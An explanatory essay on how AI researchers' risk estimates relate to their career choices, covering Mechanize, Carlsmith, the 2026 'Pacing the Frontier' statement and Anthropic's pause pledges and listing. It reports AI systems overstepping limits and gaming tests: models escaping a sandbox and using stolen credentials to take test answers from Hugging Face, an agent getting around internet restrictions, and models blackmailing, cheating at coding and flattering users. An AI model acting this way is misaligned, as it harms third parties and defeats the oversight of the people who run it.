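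Later studies mostly agree that safety is not simply a by-product of capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents, meaning systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Scores on knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. When the researchers added newer models, for a total of 40, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16, but the data were too noisy to show whether this was a real change. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests in their first seven models also disappeared when the sample grew to 18. These samples are too small to put much trust in any single correlation.

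Wang and colleagues' comparison of companies is more useful to someone choosing what to work on. They found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them. This is what one would expect if the companies' safety work could improve safety without changing capability much, though it doesn't prove that this work caused the difference.

On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights in concrete situations, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 points lower. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, likewise concludes that capability and safety seem only partially correlated. It adds that training aimed at safety made agents less vulnerable than general improvement alone would have.

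"Safety" may also be too broad a term for a single answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety tests across 134 models and found three distinct traits: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. One trait could explain only 47 percent of the variation between models, while the three together explained 77 percent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The study did not compare these traits with capability, but making a model more truthful is evidently different work from making it stricter, and the two may affect AI progress differently.

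A safety technique can speed AI up without changing any capability score, if it makes a product easier to sell and the company spends the income on a larger model. This effect was the critic's main complaint about RLHF, and correlations between test scores can't measure it.

#### Tests that give developers a target

Some safety-minded funders also pay for tests of AI capability. In an online discussion of the start-up Mechanize, one commenter blamed Open Philanthropy for funding groups such as Epoch AI, which makes FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The commenter argued that a test of something people still do better than AI shows companies what to work on next, and that companies will then train their models to do well on it.

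Ren and colleagues describe two uses of a test, which support opposite sides of this dispute. Developers compete on it, and researchers and policymakers use it to learn how capable models are. Without good tests, the forecasters and governments who need to prepare for AI would know less about how fast it is improving.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows how easily a test built for one purpose can be used for another. Its creators wanted it to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between GPQA scores and general capability, and Wang and colleagues used it as a measure of knowledge.

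Neither fact shows that GPQA or FrontierMath made AI progress faster. Researchers could check whether models improve faster at a skill after someone publishes a test of it than at similar skills with no public test. Companies would probably have found hard problems to train on anyway, so the effect of any one test may be small. A funder could reduce it further by keeping the problems private and publishing only the scores, though developers could still learn from the scores where their models were weak.

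## How estimates and career choices line up

If people chose their jobs by how dangerous they think AI is, staff at companies that build it should give lower risk estimates than researchers elsewhere. In May 2021, a MIRI employee emailed two questions to about 117 people who worked on the long-term future of AI. They came from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a few had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people (38 percent) answered.

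The second question was how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted. This outcome is broader than extinction.

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Every named employer except MIRI, including OpenAI (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
| No employer named (17 people) | 45% | 35% |
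| Everyone (44 people) | 40% | 30% |

The OpenAI respondents had the same median as the wider group outside MIRI, so MIRI is the outlier. People who named no employer also gave fairly high answers, perhaps because some of them worked at MIRI too. Suppose a share *x* of them did, the rest came from the other organisations, and they all answered like their colleagues. Then

80*x* + 28(1 − *x*) = 45, so *x* ≈ 0.33

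or five or six of the 17. That is possible, since the survey went to 17 people at MIRI and only five respondents said they worked there.

These figures are weak evidence about OpenAI's engineers. The organiser wanted answers only from people who researched long-term questions about AI, so he was mostly comparing safety and strategy researchers at different employers. No respondent listed DeepMind as their employer. Still, the OpenAI respondents had joined a company that was building AI, even though they put the chance of AI ruining most of the future's value at 21 percent on average.

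A second survey in 2021 left out OpenAI and DeepMind. Its 75 respondents gave a mean estimate of 23 percent and a median of 10 percent for an existential catastrophe due to AI. These estimates were lower than in the first survey, even though the question also covered misuse. If people at AI companies were more optimistic than others, leaving them out should have raised the estimates. But the organisers had also invited a different mix of groups, and they had offered fourteen possible answers below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal.

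### People who want AI sooner

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to found Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI developers can use to train systems to do whole jobs. The founders said they were aiming for "the full automation of the economy", which they expected to bring abundance and much higher living standards.

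Barnett and Erdil debated AI timelines shortly before they founded their company, and their estimates were about twenty years apart. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives each man's median date for US economic growth above 5 percent a year, which was 2035 to 2040 for Barnett and 2055 to 2060 for Erdil. In the transcript, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett adds that he is more conservative than Dario Amodei, who had been talking about dramatic advances by 2026 or 2027.

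They shared a view of how AI will change the economy. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu compared the idea of an intelligence explosion to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but many other changes mattered about as much. Barnett described Mechanize as a bet that most of AI's value will come from automating work broadly, rather than from "geniuses in a data center". If that is right, training AI to do ordinary jobs is one of the most useful things an engineer can do, whether the results come in 2040 or 2060.

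Barnett argues on moral grounds that faster AI progress will bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives. He thinks a violent AI takeover is possible but unlikely, and that a pause would not make it much less likely. Even if a pause did help, he thinks the risk is low enough to accept for the sake of those lives.

The earlier rule for when to wait can be used to check how much of this follows from a low risk estimate. Take someone who thinks a launch today would carry a 1 percent risk. If they care only about people alive now, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes more than

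(1 − 0.01) × 0.8% ≈ 0.79 percentage points

which is about four-fifths of the whole risk. Hardly any year of research could achieve that. If they also count future generations, the delay has to remove only about 0.085 points, less than a tenth of the risk. So a person with a 1 percent estimate could still favour waiting. To reject it, they also need Barnett's focus on the lives AI could save soon, or his belief that a pause would achieve very little.

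(The 1 percent is only an example. Barnett has given about that figure for the extinction of all intelligent life this century, but an AI that wiped out humanity would presumably count as intelligent life, so his estimate for human extinction could be higher.)

#### A change in what counts as doom

After Mechanize launched, a critic found a comment that Barnett had written in 2023. It described a scenario in which AIs gradually take over most work, people hand them control of nearly everything, and the AIs' values drift until they stop listening to humans, who end up powerless or extinct. Barnett called this "somewhat likely" and very bad, though he gave it less than a 50 percent chance. The critic took the change of tone since then as a sign that the founders were finding clever reasons to see themselves as heroes.

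Barnett answered that this was still his best guess for how things could go wrong, but that he had worded it poorly. He had failed to distinguish AIs that seize power by force, which he considers bad, from AIs that people give power to through law and trade, which he considers probably good, or at least neutral.

Barnett says his views changed on both facts and values. But a person's p(doom) can fall without any change in what they expect to happen, if they stop counting a peaceful handover as doom. Someone who agrees with every step of Barnett's 2023 scenario could still report a much higher p(doom) than he does.

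Another reader asked about AIs that break no laws but buy up farmland until people can't feed themselves. Barnett replied that this would be bad whoever did it. He doesn't expect it, because he thinks automation will create so much wealth that welfare, charity, family support, investments and jobs where customers want a human will easily provide for everyone. This is plausible while people control governments, but after handing control to AIs, people would depend on them to keep the payments going. A critic argued that taking people's land may be more profitable than trading with them when their labour is worthless but their land isn't.

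One of Mechanize's investors thought that automating ordinary work is safer than building genius-level AI. A critic doubted that anyone could automate the whole economy without also helping to automate AI research, since research is part of the economy. The critic's case is stronger if training on office work makes AI better at long projects in general, the ability Mechanize hopes to sell.

In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with nearly all the founders' views but wrote that he now understood why people who held them would start this company. He listed their beliefs that AGI is fairly far off, that the problems will be easy to solve, and that speeding up won't make them harder. Barnett expects rapid growth much sooner than Erdil does, so the last two beliefs probably did more to unite them than the first.

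#### The founders' answer to the case for doom

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to critics who think their work will destroy the world. They respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they see it as the closest thing to a standard statement of that view.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting ice cream and using contraception. On this view, developers who train an AI for helpfulness should expect it to end up wanting something strange too. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can only adjust genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think a better comparison is a child's upbringing, since a child raised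 where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably grow up to condemn it too.

Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares let nothing count against their theory. If an AI behaves badly, that supports the theory, and if the AI behaves well, it may be pretending. Barnett and colleagues point out that one could use the same reasoning to suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since the cookies might be poisoned.

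The book's online appendix lists examples of models behaving badly, including blackmailing people, cheating at programming tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues call these failings human rather than alien. That is less reassuring than it sounds because, as one reader replied, a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

The objection about testing is fairer, because a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is very hard to check. But an argument that can't be tested today can still be correct, so its untestability is a reason for uncertainty, not for a low estimate. The essay gives readers reason to doubt an estimate near 100 percent, but much less reason to lower one from 20 percent to 1 percent.

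For someone deciding whether to speed AI up, the most relevant question is whether trial and error can make it safe. Engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail for AI, because the methods have to work the first time an AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs are as hard to control as a company like Microsoft but can't take over the world, which gives people time to notice and correct problems. If Barnett and colleagues are right, people will have many chances to learn, but each chance takes time, and a company that speeds AI up leaves less time between versions.

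Each side can cite an incident from July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment. They used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and take the answers to their test. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI games its score instead of doing the task, as one of the more plausible risks. Hugging Face also detected and contained the break-in by itself, which fits their picture of people catching problems along the way. But the models had attacked another company without anyone asking them to, and OpenAI took days to connect the attack with its own test.

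#### Wanting speed without building AI

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, supports faster AI development but didn't join Mechanize. He says he turned down opportunities at major AI companies because he thinks his research at Epoch does more good. He helped found Epoch to learn more about AI and its risks, and has since become more sceptical of those risks. He worries about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence, but not much about violent takeover.

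His estimate of the danger fell, but he kept the same job and did not move to capabilities work, even though estimates and jobs usually change together. One reason may be that he considers Epoch's forecasts useful to people on every side.

Sevilla was blunt about his motives when he defended Mechanize online. He wrote that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI, and that ten years rather than twenty might make a big difference to his older relatives. He would not wait 100 years even if that cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15 percent to 1, since everyone he knows would probably be dead. He would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk a hundredfold. (He didn't think anyone actually faced this choice.)

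A person who cared only about people alive today would refuse both offers, because nearly all of those people would die during the wait. So Sevilla seems to give later generations some weight. A few posts written during an argument are not enough to calculate how much, especially as the two offers differ by less than one percentage point of risk.

Some readers objected that a person whose work affects everyone should not favour his own family, any more than a politician should. Others replied that any Epoch decision that helped Sevilla's relatives would also help everyone else their age. That is true, but a preference for one's parents can still bias a decision towards older people and against people who would be safer if advanced AI arrived later.

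### People who want it slower

Carlsmith is almost Sevilla's opposite. He wants the world to slow AI development, but in November 2025 he started at Anthropic, which is racing to build more capable AI.

He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He describes the best available plan as either getting lucky or having weaker AIs solve the problem. Getting lucky means that today's methods turn out to need no great scientific advance. Relying on weaker AIs means trusting them to make rapid progress under heavy commercial pressure, even though people will struggle to check their work and the AIs may be working against them. He had spent much of the previous year writing up a plan of this kind, which made him more pessimistic.

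Carlsmith thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better if superintelligence came a few years later. He thus disagrees with Barnett without appealing to future generations. By the rule above, if launching today carries a 20 percent risk, a three-year wait is worthwhile for people alive now when it reduces the risk by more than about 2 percentage points. Carlsmith evidently expects a larger reduction, while Barnett doubts that a pause would make much difference, so they would disagree even if they cared about the same people.

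Carlsmith justifies working at Anthropic by arguing that the company can do useful things that outsiders can't do as well, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and publishing the findings. He also thinks he could rightly work there even if the company did more harm than good overall, provided that his own work helped. He approves of what safety researchers he knows are doing at companies he considers worse.

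He is less sure that writing Claude's intended character will help much with his main worry. An AI that takes over will most likely ignore its instructions, so better instructions may not prevent a takeover. He raises this objection himself, along with the concern that Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who work on safety. If he comes to think the job is a mistake, he hopes to say so and leave.

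Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, writing that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers train it. If the risk is that close to 100 percent, even people who don't care about future generations have reason to oppose building it. At any risk above 97 percent, launching it would shorten the average life of people alive today, even if success would let them live to 1,400.

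Wanting a ban on superintelligence does not settle where a person should work. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global prohibition, and several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed an earlier call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it. Carlsmith differs from Yudkowsky and Soares most clearly on whether work inside a company could make superintelligence safe enough. He thinks existing plans are nowhere near good enough, but more promising than their harshest critics believe. If no amount of training with current methods can make superintelligence safe enough, an insider can contribute very little.

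In the table, a dash means that the person gives no figure or premise in the statements described here.

| Person | Timeline | Risk estimate | Moral premise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Growth above 5% by 2055–2060 | — | Abundance and higher living standards | Co-founded Mechanize |
| Barnett | Growth above 5% by 2035–2040 | Violent takeover "unlikely" | Saving lives soon; a peaceful handover to AI is acceptable | Co-founded Mechanize |
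| Besiroglu | About 20% sooner than Erdil | — | Abundance and higher living standards | Co-founded Mechanize |
| Sevilla | — | Not very concerned about violent takeover | Extra weight for people he loves | Supports speed, stayed in research |
| Carlsmith | — | Double-digit chance of losing humanity's whole future | Counts the long-term future as well as people alive now | Joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character |
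| Yudkowsky and Soares | — | Near certain, if anyone builds superintelligence | — | Campaign for a global ban |

These people's risk estimates line up with whether they want AI sooner or later, but are much less useful for predicting who employs them. The sample is also limited to people who explained themselves in public, and someone who took a capabilities job because it was interesting and nearby would have had little reason to write an essay about it.

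### Employees who asked for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

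An online copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories from the first day, 267 of them anonymous. A day later there were 1,224. Amodei, Carlsmith, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did John Schulman, whose team Christiano credited with ChatGPT. Many signatories do capabilities work by any definition, including OpenAI's pretraining systems lead and people who work on its reinforcement learning.

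The 2026 signatures are better evidence than AE Studio's survey that people work on things they want the option to slow. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, whose work may advance capabilities as a side effect, but some of the signers have jobs making models more capable. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

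#### Why someone might race and ask for brakes

Both can be reasonable. Suppose a company ranks the possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), as follows:

| | Rivals slow down | Rivals keep going |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 1 |
| The company keeps going | 3 | 2 |

The company does better to slow down if its rivals do, and to keep going if they keep going. So it can race today and sincerely want everyone to stop. It needs a reliable way to check that the others have stopped.

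Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would rather keep going even when its rivals slow down, because it can then take the lead. Swapping the 4 and the 3 in the table produces this game. Checking whether companies keep the agreement is then not enough, and somebody also has to punish those that break it. The signatories asked for both technical and governance tools, so they may have had either game in mind. Carlsmith thinks some developers would keep going whatever anyone else did, in which case only enforcement would stop them.

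The reasoning is even easier for a single employee. The company keeps going if one engineer leaves, so quitting does not produce the outcome in the top row. But an employee who just liked the job and wanted a clear conscience could make the same argument. Signing the statement also involved little risk or commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so few of their staff would have feared for their careers, and the signatories promised nothing about their own work.

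#### How much the signatures reveal

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints a count of the first evening's signatures by employer, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

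Anthropic employees were about three times as likely as OpenAI employees to have signed. Anthropic may attract people who worry about AI, people may start to worry after they join, or more of them may have signed because their chief executive had. The Google figure is rougher because the signatories included staff from Google Cloud and elsewhere, while 10,219 is far too few to be all of Google's employees.

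The other 96 percent or so did not necessarily disagree with the statement. Many may not have seen it on its first day, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on senior people.

We can learn even less about risk estimates from the signatures. Soares complained that the opening sentence, that a better future "is not guaranteed", hides a disagreement between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and others who put it above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, somebody would close it at once. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, because it let more people sign. Both can be right, but people with estimates of 2 percent and 90 percent could sign the same text, so we can't infer a signer's estimate from the signature.

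The signatories disagreed about what should follow, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes. Vie McCoy of OpenAI opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wanted the option of an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Nolan that many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause and were mainly concerned about how the technology was advancing.

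The break-in probably affected some of them. Sam Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of acceleration, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". If events can make people this much more cautious within a few days, the estimate someone gave when they took the job may be a poor guide to what they think now.

### Whether beliefs choose jobs or jobs change beliefs

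Suppose a survey finds that people at AI companies give an average risk of 16 percent and people elsewhere give 34. There are two simple ways this could happen. (All the numbers are invented.)

In the first, half of 100 researchers start with an estimate of 10 percent and half with 40. Four-fifths of the first half join AI companies, and so do a fifth of the second half. Nobody changes their mind. The average at the companies is then

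(40 × 10% + 10 × 40%) ÷ 50 = 16%

and the average elsewhere is 34 percent. In the second, everyone starts at 25 percent and chooses a job by tossing a coin. Those at the companies then drift down by 9 points, and the rest drift up by 9. The averages are again 16 and 34.

So a comparison of employers on one date, like the 2021 survey, can't distinguish the two or rule out a third cause. For example, people who distrust long theoretical arguments might both give lower estimates and prefer hands-on engineering.

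The order of events gives a little evidence about whether beliefs shaped career choices or the reverse. Carlsmith had published his main views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, and he cited that as one protection against the company's influence. The founders of Mechanize had voiced doubts about the standard arguments for some time before they started the company. In these cases the beliefs mostly came first and probably affected the choice. But Barnett's views changed between 2023 and 2025, while he was working on AI at Epoch, and nobody knows how they would have developed if he had spent those years at MIRI.

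People don't always notice such effects in themselves. One Anthropic employee, responding to Carlsmith's announcement, doubted that owning shares influenced their judgement much, and thought their friends, their status and the wish to have inside knowledge mattered far more. Another reader pointed out that being unaware of an influence is only weak evidence that it isn't there.

#### An experiment with lawsuits

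In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and several colleagues tested whether taking a side changes how people judge evidence. They gave pairs of participants the file of a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver, and randomly assigned the two roles within each pair. Before bargaining, each participant predicted what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for getting close.

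All participants read the same file, but some learned their role before reading it and others afterwards. When they learned it before, the motorcyclists' predictions exceeded the drivers' by about $18,600 on average, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle.

The roles were assigned at random, so the participants' earlier beliefs can't explain the difference. They also weren't just pretending for the sake of the negotiation, since an honest prediction gave them the best chance of the bonus. Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed the conclusions they drew from the file.

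This is good evidence that a role can bias people's judgement, but it doesn't show how much a job at an AI company lowers somebody's risk estimate. The participants bargained for small sums in a single session, whereas an employee spends years among colleagues and has far more at stake. The participants also faced an opponent, which might make people more partisan than an ordinary job does. Their predictions could be compared with a judge's award, but nobody can check a p(doom) that way, so a bias about AI could last longer.

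On the older arguments, Carlsmith and the founders of Mechanize resemble the participants who read the file before they had a side. But they will read everything published since they took their jobs with their side already chosen. If the experiment is a guide, the conclusions they reached before taking those jobs are more trustworthy than their interpretations of an event like the Hugging Face break-in.

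The same goes for safety researchers. MIRI's staff have spent years arguing that AI is extremely dangerous, and a safety researcher who came to think the risk was tiny would have to admit that their work mattered less than they had hoped. One researcher who discussed the 2021 survey noted that higher risk estimates make his own work seem more important.

A better test would follow the same people over time. Researchers could record the estimates of everyone who applies for jobs at AI companies, ask again two years later, and compare applicants who narrowly got an offer with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should start out very similar, so if their estimates had diverged, the jobs would be the likely reason. Safety training programmes could also ask participants for their estimates at the start and track who goes into capabilities work.

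Babcock and Loewenstein found that explaining the bias to participants did not reduce it, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. Carlsmith did something close to this when he published the main objections to his new job. Barnett and colleagues list weaknesses only in the case against them, though few people would list the weaknesses in their own case in a rebuttal.

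## Speeding up AI for commercial gain

Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest stock offering on record. In its prospectus, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). People who defend selling such a technology, and thereby speeding up its development, tend to argue either that profit is a permissible motive or that revenue is a means to safety. Critics reply that profit distorts people's judgement of the danger.

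Knowing that someone speeds up AI for money does little to settle whether they should. A baker may want to get rich, but customers mainly care whether the bread is safe. If AI were about as dangerous as bread, few people would mind engineers making a fortune from it. But if it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, people are in just as much danger when an engineer speeds it up out of curiosity or compassion. So whether someone may do this work for money depends on whether the risk is acceptable for other reasons. Motive still helps predict what a person will do when safety costs a lot of money.

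### Anthropic's case for selling AI

In 2023 Anthropic explained why it builds the kind of AI system it worries about. It expected many of the worst safety problems to appear only in systems close to human ability, and it thought that some safety methods, such as debate, could only work on large models. Researchers who want to study these problems and methods therefore need frontier models, which are very expensive to train, and customers help pay for them. In the same statement, Anthropic accepted that it had to avoid accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies.

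A company with customers may also have more influence than a research institute. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the company wanted a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful. Amodei gave a further reason in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He called Anthropic's approach "a middle way".

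This argument can fail in several ways. Safety researchers may need a very good model without needing the best one or needing to sell it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but didn't release it until the gap between Claude and other companies' public models had narrowed. Investors paid for that work, which suggests that a company can do useful safety research before it has any sales, though they might not have paid for it indefinitely.

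Extra revenue also has to increase safety more than it increases danger. Sales fund chips as well as safety researchers, and they show competitors that there is money to be made, which was the main complaint about ChatGPT. Anthropic's revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 13 times the figure a year earlier. That growth would support the company's argument only if its safety work had grown enough to offset the faster progress that the rest of the money paid for.

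In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. In 2023, speeding up AI was a side effect that Anthropic said it wanted to avoid. If Mowshowitz is right, it is now how the company intends to make money. CBS News reports that Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that a flaw in one model could pass unnoticed to the next.

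### What Anthropic promised

A late-2025 critique of Anthropic's governance collected evidence that the company had abandoned earlier assurances. Two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, had the impression that Anthropic was committed to not pushing the frontier. A writer who spoke to Amodei in October 2022 understood that the company would build the best models for research but release only "second-best" ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said was more capable than any model then on the market.

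Some employees replied that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, only something the company was generally trying to do at the time. That may be true, but a company that raises money partly on its reputation for restraint has a duty to correct an investor who has misunderstood how much restraint it promised. One safety researcher thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, but that its leaders had been either dishonest or negligent in predicting whether they would. His view separates Anthropic's strategy from its assurances, which the critique tends to conflate. The strategy could be right even if the assurances are unreliable, though outsiders would then need some other way to check what the company does.

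The critique also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety laws in Europe, California and New York, which would be hard to reconcile with using commercial influence to make the whole industry safer. It argued that nobody had said what evidence would lead the company to stop. In 2023 Anthropic had written that it should act as though alignment might turn out to be extremely hard until it had good evidence otherwise. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. Both statements can be sincere, but a company will behave very differently depending on whether it requires evidence of safety before it continues or evidence of danger before it slows down.

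#### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the replacement as "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

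Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* explains that the policy includes the argument that a company which pauses alone leaves the frontier to the developers with the weakest protections. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards, and thought an honest statement of what the company would do was better than a promise nobody would keep. But it warned that many other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's.

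Kaplan's defence is hard to accept because people wanted the pledge for a time when competitors were moving fast. A promise to pause only when pausing has no downside is hardly worth making. If pausing alone would make the world more dangerous, Anthropic was right to drop the pledge but should not have made it in 2023, and anyone who joined the company because of it did so on a false premise.

The new rule also limits how much a pause can improve safety. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and finds a problem that needs a year of work. It can pause for three months, but then a rival catches up and Anthropic resumes with nine months of the work undone. If every company adopts the rule, only the leader pauses, and for no longer than its lead.

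### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some of their work later that year. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until the 28th. At the end of the month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

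These decisions are the best evidence that commercial companies can put safety first, because a cancelled release costs sales and neither company waited for its rivals to agree. They also weaken Kaplan's argument a little, since both paused alone, at least for a few weeks, without obviously letting a less careful competitor take the lead.

But OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing failures that it had already had to disclose, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. A company interested only in profit might also stop for two weeks after its product attacked another business, to avoid lawsuits. The harder test is whether a company will stop for months over a danger that has not yet hurt anybody, when the model is ready and customers are waiting. No event in 2026 fully tested this, although the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra came close.

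Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes Amodei as believing that an extra year or two, if researchers used it to advance alignment, "could greatly reduce the risk" that something goes seriously wrong. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to want a delay, even if they count only people alive today. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit independent evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. This reading is consistent with Amodei's essay, which asks for coordination, but it means the essay commits Anthropic to much less than its title suggests.

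### The stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it and its founders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. Private sales to companies such as Google and Nvidia brought in another $26 billion. By then OpenAI had postponed its own listing.

At the opening ceremony, Amodei promised that the company would pace both training and release, and would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its models are safe. He added that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports his remarks at length. The promise sounds stronger than the February policy because it has no exception for fast competitors. But the February policy itself replaced a written commitment, and this promise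 was made only in a speech, with no test of when confidence is high enough.

In an interview the same day, Amodei compared recent progress to being able to drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and said that Anthropic would choose 90 and use the rest of its new capacity to build the model properly. That would give up most of the possible gain in speed, but Anthropic would still be moving 50% faster than before. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that METR, which now also evaluates the company, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. That would be about 120 miles an hour in Amodei's comparison, rather than 90.

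#### Whether Anthropic can afford to stop

The listing makes it easier for Anthropic to afford a short pause. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion before the offering. About $92 billion from its own share sales and the $26 billion from private buyers would bring that to nearly $250 billion, before fees. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that about $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments for computing power and infrastructure fall due within a year. The company could therefore cover more than three years of payments at that rate from cash, and it could keep selling its existing models while it paused work on new ones. This makes Amodei's remark that the listing strengthens Anthropic's resolve at least financially plausible.

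A long pause looks harder for Anthropic. Those commitments total $895 billion, about eleven times its annual sales at late October's rate. It has agreed to pay for far more computing power than it could use without continued rapid growth, and customers may leave if a rival's model is clearly better. So the financial pressure on Anthropic depends partly on how long a safety problem takes to fix.

#### Who can overrule whom

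Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial stake in the company and who choose a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

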